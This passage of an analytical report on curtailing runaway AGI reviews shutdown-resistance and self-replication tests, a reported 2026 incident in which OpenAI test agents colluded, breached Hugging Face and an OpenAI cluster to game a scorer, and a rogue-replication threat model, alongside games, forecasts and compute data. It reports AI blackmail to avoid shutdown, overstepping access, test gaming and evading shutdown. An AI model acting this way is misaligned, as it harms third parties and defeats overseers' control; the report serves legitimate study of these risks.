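Researchers at Google DeepMind instead told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, which was to keep asking for the next problem, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model protecting its own existence should have resisted more after being told that. More likely, the models were trying to finish their assigned work and treated the shutdown notice as an obstacle.

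Anthropic's blackmail experiment is harder to explain in this way. Claude 4 could infer from fictional emails that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *OpenLife* (Masumori, 2026) cites a foraging simulation in which language-model agents, when resources were scarce, could put their own survival ahead of their assigned tasks and even attack competitors. The researchers designed both scenarios around a threat to the system's survival. The results show that models can behave this way, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

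Developers may be able to train AI agents not to resist shutdown, with some loss of performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents in simple grid games to be indifferent to how long a game lasts, so that they had no reason to prolong it. Thorstad considers a game where an agent has two moves but can gain three more by pressing a button. He calculates that an ordinary agent presses the button and collects both available coins, while an indifferent one presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer game offered a thousand coins. A lone developer could accept that loss, but among hundreds of competing owners, those who refused would get more work out of their systems.

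### Tests of spreading

To replicate itself, an AI agent has to install a complete working copy on other machines without human supervision. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), the copy must include the model weights, the application code and the environment in which they run. A large model also needs a machine powerful enough to hold it, so a frontier system cannot spread through home computers as an ordinary virus does.

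RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that Black and colleagues published in 2025, covers four abilities involved in self-replication: obtaining money and other resources, getting hold of model weights, setting up copies on new computers, and keeping those copies running. Its 86 tasks are grouped into 20 families. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the families, and in nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks. Models could rent cloud computers and write programs that spread themselves, but they struggled with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models posed a credible threat of self-replication.

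Allowing ten attempts is a lenient standard, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten. That success rate would be enough for a system that could keep trying unnoticed, but not for one whose first failure alerted a security team.

AISI later reported that success on its replication-related tasks had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It cautioned that the tasks were controlled and simplified, and that success on them did not mean a model could replicate in the real world. Part of the reason is that the abilities have to work together. If a model had a 60% chance of passing each of the four stages RepliBench covers, its chance of passing all four would be about 13%.

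*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts RepliBench as weak evidence that AI systems cannot replicate autonomously, and a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues, which tested fewer but more complete scenarios, as weak evidence that they can. Neither showed a system replicating for long without human help while it had to find resources, avoid detection and obtain more compute.

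Pan's systems already had access to the machines they copied themselves to, but in a test by the nonprofit Palisade Research, the systems had to break in first. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that three open-weight Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, could each get into a vulnerable server and install a working copy of themselves there. The copy could then do the same to another server, and Palisade shows a chain of three such steps. Palisade also tested successive generations of frontier models, and their success rates rose from almost nothing to substantial levels. It expects open-weight models to keep improving too.

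This test is more directly relevant to Aguirre's claim than RepliBench, because anyone can download these models and no developer can withdraw them. But the servers had known weaknesses and nobody was defending them, and the copies did not have to earn money or hide. Palisade showed that a model can spread under favourable conditions, but did not show that a population of copies could survive while people were trying to remove it.

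### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents under reduced safeguards. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

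Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), says that on 8 July an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents were posting there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had joined in and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in total.

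On 11 July about 700 of these agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took control of some of its servers and copied private data. Early the next day many of the agents stopped at the same time, including all the main coordinators the investigators had identified, probably because something outside the agents ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. Agents then turned back to OpenAI's systems. On 19 July a security alert led OpenAI to investigate, and the same day agents gained full control of one of its research clusters. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

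The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they were looking through Hugging Face's datasets for solutions that would let them pass the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that they had already worked out the hidden codes within hours of setting up their message board. The agents had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed that the scorer would examine their transcripts and reject codes obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

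The investigators had AI systems sort the reasons given by 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could give more than one reason.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
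| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The scorer was the main target for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or other agents' records were the main target for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues relied on AI systems for these classifications and did not have time to check them closely. They found that the systems made errors and sometimes took the attackers' side too readily. The scorer's large lead is probably real, but the smaller differences may not be.

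### Power-seeking or task pursuit?

There is good evidence that the agents were pursuing their tasks and aiming for a passing score. When they tampered with their transcripts, the reasons they gave always concerned the automated scorer, never people. They also showed little attachment to staying in operation. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, or end their runs, to gather information for the others. One agent approved such an experiment only if the volunteer accepted "permadeath". Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents tried to copy their own weights elsewhere.

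Yet the agents also did much of what the argument for instrumental goals predicts. OpenAI found that some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access, information and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Many joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help. Omohundro and Bostrom expected AI to seek power as a means to other goals, and did not claim it would want power for its own sake. The agents sought power for the sake of a test score, although more power could not have improved that score.

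So the agent in this incident began seeking power in pursuit of its task. Anyone trying to curtail a runaway needs to know when such behaviour would end. An agent pursuing a test score has no more use for stolen credentials once it has passed, whereas one told to make money or advance AI research can always use more power.

The group's willingness to sacrifice members also makes shutdown resistance a poor measure of the danger. Researchers test whether a single agent tries to keep running, but these agents could accept their own end because others would continue the work. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. Salib's worry about a successor's goals did not arise, because the two had the same goal.

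It took only one agent's message to draw hundreds of others into the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for some hours. A few refused, but this did not prevent the attack. One recognised the activity as malicious and avoided it. Another reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems, but went ahead after a fellow agent posted "GO". About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one internal research model, so the group was much less varied than the AGIs and their owners would be if AGI proliferated.

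That model seems to have acquired the behaviour in ordinary training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the test environment and to communicate without permission became more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that training had reinforced the probing. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, about an earlier METR assessment, also traces the motive to training, in which companies reward models for convincing them that a problem is solved, by whatever means the models can find. Other developers who train models this way could get similar results without intending to.

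Cotra, one of the three investigators, is much more alarmed. Six months earlier, the typical known case of an AI cheating on a test involved a single agent that edited a file or looked up an answer. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that, compared with those cases, this incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months AI agents will be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, and that they could then draw newer models into it as the company hands over more of its work. A reader replied that the agents may simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks. Cotra's forecast concerns what agents will be able to do, so it does not depend on their motives in this incident, and it should be easier to judge by the end of February 2027.

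OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it already used on other work would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also built a new test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, and found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's standard instructions and software. Both findings are OpenAI's assessments of its own safeguards, made in hindsight. OpenAI did end the runs, lock away the model's weights and pause some of its training, which it could do because the agents were running on its own computers. If thousands of people had held the same model, no single company could have done any of this.

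### What a self-sustaining population would need

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) considers what might happen to AI agents that no one controls. They would first need a copy of their weights, which they could get if a developer published them, someone stole them or an AI copied itself out. To grow into a large population, they would need income to pay for compute and a way to keep authorities from shutting them down. According to PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down well-hidden clusters of such agents. METR nevertheless prioritised tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt over a special test threshold for this danger.

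| What the population needs | How close AI systems have come | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone can download open-weight models, and some have copied themselves in tests | Developers, by guarding weights or not publishing them |
| Income | Models have done parts of the work in tests, but had trouble with identity checks | Banks, payment companies and customers |
| Compute | Models have rented computers and broken into weak test servers | Cloud companies, chip sellers and owners of poorly secured machines |
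| Evasion of shutdown | OpenAI's agents operated for days before anyone traced the attack to them | Security teams, police and other governments |

Whether such a population grows depends on its profits. Suppose each copy costs $7,000 a month to run and earns $7,700. If the agents spend the surplus on more copies, the population grows by 10% a month and doubles in a little over seven months. If authorities find and shut down one copy in ten each month, the population slowly shrinks, so they can stop its growth without finding every copy. If each copy earned $14,000, the population would double every month, and authorities would have to shut down half of it each month to hold it steady.

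Honest work might not bring in that kind of profit. If AGI is widespread, anyone can rent or run a similar system, and competition would push the price of its work down toward the cost of the computers. An uncontrolled population of AI systems would then have to rely on crime, stolen compute or willing owners. Theft and fraud leave victims with a reason to look for the source. Willing owners are harder to deal with, because the AI system doesn't need to hide from them and they can pass the identity checks that it fails.

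A population of AGIs could sustain itself without being able to improve itself to superintelligence. AI research takes chips for experiments, and agents that spend nearly all their earnings on staying in operation would have few to spare. They might become more capable mainly by obtaining new models that frontier developers published or failed to protect, in which case halting frontier development would hold them back too. But if research labour can largely replace compute, as in one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates, even a fairly small hidden group might improve itself with the chips it already had. Halting frontier development would not stop that group, and might give it time to catch up.

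## Simulation games and expert surveys

A halt to frontier development needs the consent of people who expect to lose something by it. Nobody has yet had AGI and had to decide whether to develop it further, so researchers have studied such decisions in role-playing games, and in one case paid participants to race. Other researchers have asked forecasters when AGI will arrive and how fast progress would be after that.

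### Playing the parties

Intelligence Rising is a board game about competition to build advanced AI. It is usually played by four teams representing governments, such as the United States and China, and companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. A full game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), and Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, says attempts to shorten it much further failed.

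TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game played in Paris by 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team had decided to block all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The export ban is evidence about what people find tempting when they play a leading power, but the higher risk of invasion only reflects what the game's designers believe, since they and the moderator decide what follows from each move.

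Over 43 games in four years, facilitators repeatedly saw players reach international agreements and then struggle to maintain them. This pattern fits the formal models of such agreements, but it rests on the facilitators' own account, and the games vary in ways that make them hard to compare. For example, the number of teams depends partly on how many people turn up, so a game with many teams that went badly would provide little evidence about whether more developers make a runaway harder to curtail.

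The AI Futures Project runs tabletop exercises in which one player controls the AI and draws its goals at random, so the others cannot be sure whether it is on their side. In one game, similar to the group's Plan A, the American executive was far more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In another game, called "Optimal China", China was worried and competent, and it considered American dominance as unacceptable as human extinction. The American side and the companies behaved as the players expected them to in reality, and the AIs won easily.

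China had much less leverage in that game than the United States had in the other. So a major power's desire for a halt may not be enough if that power is not in the lead. Each result comes from a single play, though, and the rules of the first game assumed that the American government was determined to stop, which is in doubt in reality.

The research organisation RAND puts players closer to the real decision in its "Day After AGI" exercises, where they act as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council. They face a crisis that also signals progress towards more powerful AI. A simulated national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible courses of action, and the committee recommends one to the president. Rich Girven, who works on the series, writes that by October 2025 the team had run 52 two-hour sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player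 hours, which works out at about 13 players a session. According to RAND's "Day After" AGI Games page, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". A later report in the series, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises with 119 participants, including senior government officials. Their scenario is a pandemic that begins with the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. This is closer to Aguirre's worry about proliferation than to his worry about racing.

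All the players in RAND's exercises act for the same government, and the scenario's writers decide what China does. The exercises can therefore show what experienced people would recommend to a president under pressure, but studying whether two frightened governments would calm or provoke each other requires a game with players on both sides.

### A race for money

Players in these games lose nothing by being reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, however, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paid online participants according to how a race turned out. They paired the participants and told each to act for a company in a race for "technological supremacy". The instructions never mentioned AI, so the experiment is about technological races in general.

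In each round, both participants chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also paid 1.4 units more in that round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2. If they were level, they split the prize. A winner who had played Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

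The table gives a participant's average earnings in units, calculated from these rules for a race of nine rounds, the expected length.

| Own choices | Rival's choices | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Unsafe once, otherwise Safe | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
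| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When the maximum risk is 90%, always taking Unsafe steps is ruinous. But a participant facing a careful rival can win the whole prize by taking a single Unsafe step, with only a 10% risk of losing it. Participants are therefore tempted to be slightly more reckless than their rivals, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

The main analysis covers 338 participants, who chose Unsafe about 58% of the time from the second round on. The share was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two predictions, and both failed. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and people who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to play Unsafe. They added the 10% group after the first results did not match their model.

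Among the other patterns examined, the clearest was that participants responded to their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had played Unsafe as after the rival had played Safe, which is enough to turn a 45% chance into 66%. But the evidence for this pattern is weaker than that figure suggests. For a participant who had just played Safe, the ratio is about 1.9 in the main model and about 1.3 in another model in the same paper, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. The lower estimate narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

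The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. When both participants had just played Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this result is barely significant (p = 0.048) and is no longer significant if the model leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113). When a participant had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect of being behind is slightly in the opposite direction.

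Participants may also have played Unsafe for a simpler reason than fear of falling behind. Under the rules, only a participant who won or tied could suffer a setback, so someone who was sure to lose could play Unsafe at no risk and collect the extra 1.4 units every round. A trailing AI developer is not protected from setbacks in this way.

Earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han review, bear more directly on racing pressure. People often took greater risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner took more of the prize, although the effect varied with the rules and with who was playing. The new experiment did not vary the competition at all. Every participant had one rival and the same prize, and nobody could stop the race or propose a truce. It therefore cannot test whether people would be more careful with less to lose or fewer rivals. The participants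 were also a long way from anyone who will make the real decision. Their average age was 28, 44% were from South Africa, and the most they could earn on top of a £2 fee was £5. (Han received funding from the Future of Life Institute, which published Aguirre's essay.)

### How fast after AGI?

Whether a government has to prepare a halt in advance or can wait and see depends on whether superintelligence is likely to follow AGI within months or decades. The research group AI Impacts put a closely related question to 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues, in an October 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). The researchers presented a version of the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster in under five years. A majority of respondents thought there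 was at least about an even chance that the argument was broadly right.

That is striking support for a claim sceptics treat as fringe, but it does not establish Aguirre's default claim, because an intelligence explosion is not necessarily a runaway. The answers are also three years old, and publishing on AI does not make someone good at forecasting it.

For METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) estimated how much progress would speed up in several hypothetical situations. The pilot was meant to find out where informed people disagree. Eighteen participants are enough for that, but much too few to measure expert opinion.

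The Forecasting Research Institute runs a larger panel of AI scientists, industry and policy specialists, economists and superforecasters. It surveyed them in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is more demanding than the ordinary one.

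The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047. These dates leave out the 20% chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying the experts' date probabilities by 80% to account for this gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

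The published highlights contain no forecast of how long superintelligence would take to follow, or of whether governments would agree to a halt. The closest question was how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale whose top level, 10, is comparable to the rise of humans. On average, experts gave that level an 11% chance and the level below it, comparable to agriculture, a 24% chance. Their most likely outcome, at 35%, was an AI comparable to electricity. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the claims of AI company heads about imminent superintelligence.

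### How far to trust the forecasts

The panel has so far tended to underestimate AI progress. In the spring 2026 survey, it predicted the length of the longest software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The record when the survey opened was an hour and a half, and the median prediction was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so most of the progress predicted for the year had happened within three weeks.

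The median expert also expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030. That is less than one and a half doublings from the Mythos result, so AI would reach it in the second half of 2027 even if the figure doubled only once a year. The Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

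The most aggressive forecasts are not necessarily right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI after 2030 predicted 2025 slightly better than people who expected it by then, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they disagree about what those scores imply for later progress.

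The wording of a question can also change what a forecast means. The Institute at first reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030, but it had asked them to predict what share of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description. An answer of 23% could mean a 23% chance that the whole panel will choose "rapid", or near certainty that about a quarter of it will. The blogger titotal explained the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and the Institute corrected both its report and the announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question avoids this ambiguity by asking for the chance that a majority will agree, although that is still a forecast of opinion.

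The dates also leave unclear whether a forecaster expects a runaway to be curtailed. One forecaster may expect AGI in 2050 because the research is hard, and so think there will be little to curtail before then. Another may give the same date because they expect governments to hold AGI back for twenty years, which is a prediction that curtailment will work.

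## Data on how concentrated AI development is and how fast it spreads

To hold AGI back, a government would need to know how many developers to stop, who owns their chips, and how soon others could copy what they built. Aguirre's condition is that AGI be "relatively centralized". In late 2026, chip ownership comes close to meeting that condition, development is further from it, and trained models hardly meet it at all.

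### The developers

The number of frontier AI developers depends on how they are defined. Epoch AI tracks the computing power of five laboratories, all owned by American companies: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American "frontier champions" against a changing group of dozens in China. American security agencies named six of the Chinese companies in a warning in September. A halt covering Epoch AI's five laboratories and those six companies would need all eleven to agree. Amodei, whose company Anthropic is one of the eleven, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI".

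The leaders are also close in capability. The table gives Epoch AI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index for models released by late May 2026.

| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 |
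| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 |

The American models are within about four points of each other, roughly three months of progress at the recent pace, and their margins of error overlap. An American company that paused alone for half a year could expect several rivals to pass it. The rankings also change quickly. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, ranked third in the world in July on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. By September it was ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI (the former xAI), according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

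### The chips

Ownership of compute is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Since other American companies also own chips, the American share must be higher. Google owns the most, because it designs its own chips as well as buying Nvidia's. An article on longform.social, using Epoch's estimates, puts Microsoft's holdings at the equivalent of just under 3.5 million H100s (Nvidia's standard AI chip of 2023), Amazon's at 2.5 million, Meta's at 2.25 million and Oracle's at just over 1 million.

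These figures are partly guesswork. Nvidia has disclosed that about half of its data-centre revenue comes from its four or five largest customers, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Epoch AI cannot identify the owners of a significant minority of chips.

Companies that train AI models often use chips owned by other companies. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI rents most of its compute, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and that Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. A few suppliers could therefore stop two of the leading developers by cutting off their compute, though the suppliers earn a great deal from these developers, and Google competes with both.

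A rule that bound only the laboratories would miss much of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of that compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. The rest could in principle train other developers' models. A rule that bound the five big owners would cover most of the world's AI compute, but not all. If the H100 figures and the 71% describe the same date, companies outside the five hold the equivalent of more than 5 million H100s.

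The supply of new chips depends on even fewer firms. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon design most of the chips in Epoch's data, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their advanced ones using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Huawei relies mainly on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC, which can't buy ASML's best machines because of export controls. If TSMC stopped production, the growth in compute that shortens the window in Gan's model would nearly stop too. But the millions of chips already installed would keep running, and an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would not need new ones.

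### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models and the best Chinese models are now mostly the same models. The lag between countries and the lag between closed and open models are therefore nearly the same measurement, although commentators often quote them as separate facts.

| Measured by | What the tests covered | Following model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Many public benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Best open-weight model on each day | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
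| CAISI | Five fields, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability, mid-2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Cyber tasks only, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber tasks only, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models lag closed ones by four months is based on a lenient test. For each day, its researchers found the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. To allow for error, they recalculated the scores many times from resampled data and counted the open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations, so a model that was probably still slightly worse could pass. When they instead required the open model to have the higher actual score, the lag grew to six months.

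The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated a longer lag, partly because it used tests that developers had not seen. DeepSeek's V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI found that overall it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. V4 Pro scored 97% to GPT-5.5's 100% on a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, but 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap, by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's estimate of four months gives about the eight months that CAISI found, so the two results may not conflict.

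The private tests can underrate open models. Testers often run these models through outside companies to keep their questions secret, and a poor installation can make a model look worse than it is. CAISI ran V4 Pro itself and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to check the installation. CAISI's charts show American models increasing their lead, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that Artificial Analysis's index shows a steady gap, and that CAISI, as a US agency, probably has a political agenda.

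AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a narrowing gap between open and closed models, but only in cyber skills. In 2025, open models trailed by 6 to 10 months. In 2026, GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and one from just under seven months earlier in a simulated attack on a company network. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse in the simulated attack than a seven-month-old closed model that was not at the frontier even when new, so a range of 4 to 7 months understates DeepSeek's lag.

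How Kimi K3 compares with the best American models depends on the test. When it appeared in July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten them at front-end coding, the part of programming that deals with what users see. But a week later, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. Given 41 known flaws in a browser component, it never ran code of its own choosing, which the best models did about 20 times. It did complete the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which only a few closed models had done before.

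Someone outside the leading companies can probably match a public frontier model in four to eight months, but takes longer on the hardest tasks. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the Chinese lag might grow to as much as nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on copying.

All of these lags come from a period when the leaders sold access to most of their best models. If a developer used its strongest system only for its own research, rivals could not test or imitate it, and the figures would not show the developer's real lead. The same lag would also matter more in a runaway, because at ten times the present pace, six months would bring as much progress as five years do today.

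### Five routes

AI models spread fastest through open release. Moonshot first offered K3 as a service on 16 July 2026 and later published the weights, as TechInformed confirms, so they can no longer be recalled. Safeguards are little obstacle after a release. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task but did it when the evaluators asked again. The hardware needed to run such models is also getting cheaper. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

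The second route is theft or leaking of weights that the developer meant to keep private. No theft of a current frontier model's weights is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none has happened, since both the thief and the victim would have reasons to keep it secret. The best-known leak involved Meta's first LLaMA model. Meta gave the weights only to approved researchers in February 2023, but about a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download. This required no hacking, because one of the many recipients had broken the terms of access.

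Followers can also use distillation, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that a common use today is producing synthetic training data, and that researchers largely regard the practice as legitimate if they are not building a commercial competitor. The dispute is over companies that use it to build one. According to Fox News, Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In September three American security agencies accused those companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

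Both accusers stand to gain from the accusation, and neither figure shows how much capability was transferred. If each of the 16 million exchanges ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens. That would be far too few to train a large model from scratch, which takes trillions, but it could be plenty to teach an existing model to reason or use tools. Distillation needs a better model to question, so this route would close if frontier models stopped improving or if the leading developers stopped selling access to them.

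Published research spreads the methods themselves. Google researchers, for example, developed distillation in 2015 for image and speech recognition and published it, and companies now use it to copy Google's own models. Nobody can withdraw a published idea, and anyone can keep it for free. The remaining route is falling training costs, which let a later developer with an ordinary budget repeat work that once needed an enormous one, even if nobody leaks, sells or publishes a model.

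### When a hundredth of the compute is enough

Suppose a developer first reaches AGI with a training run of 10²⁷ operations, twice Epoch's (speculative) figure for xAI's Grok 4. An H100 working at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so the run would need about 290,000 H100s for 100 days. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $1.4 billion. Only a few companies could do that. A run of 10²⁵ operations, also for 100 days, would need 2,900 chips and cost $14 million, which thousands of companies, most governments and some criminal organisations could afford.

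If a capability initially requires 10²⁷ operations and better methods cut the compute it needs by a factor of g each year, it will require only 10²⁵ operations after ln(100)/ln(g) years.

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until 10²⁵ is enough | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 |
| 6 | 2.6 | A value in between |
| 10 | 2.0 | The 2026 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list |
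| 16 | 1.7 | Scher, 2025, median |
| 60 | 1.1 | Scher, 2025, weighted average |

The estimates differ so widely mainly because they measure different things. Anson Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and asked how much less compute each year's methods needed to predict text equally well. They left out what developers do after the main phase of training, such as teaching a model to reason step by step, which has produced much of the progress since. Aaron Scher studied models from 2023 to 2025, counted everything that raises benchmark scores, and tracked the model that reached each level with the least compute. His two figures come from the same data and differ only in how he averaged the rates for different levels of capability. He described the analysis as quick and said it might contain major mistakes.

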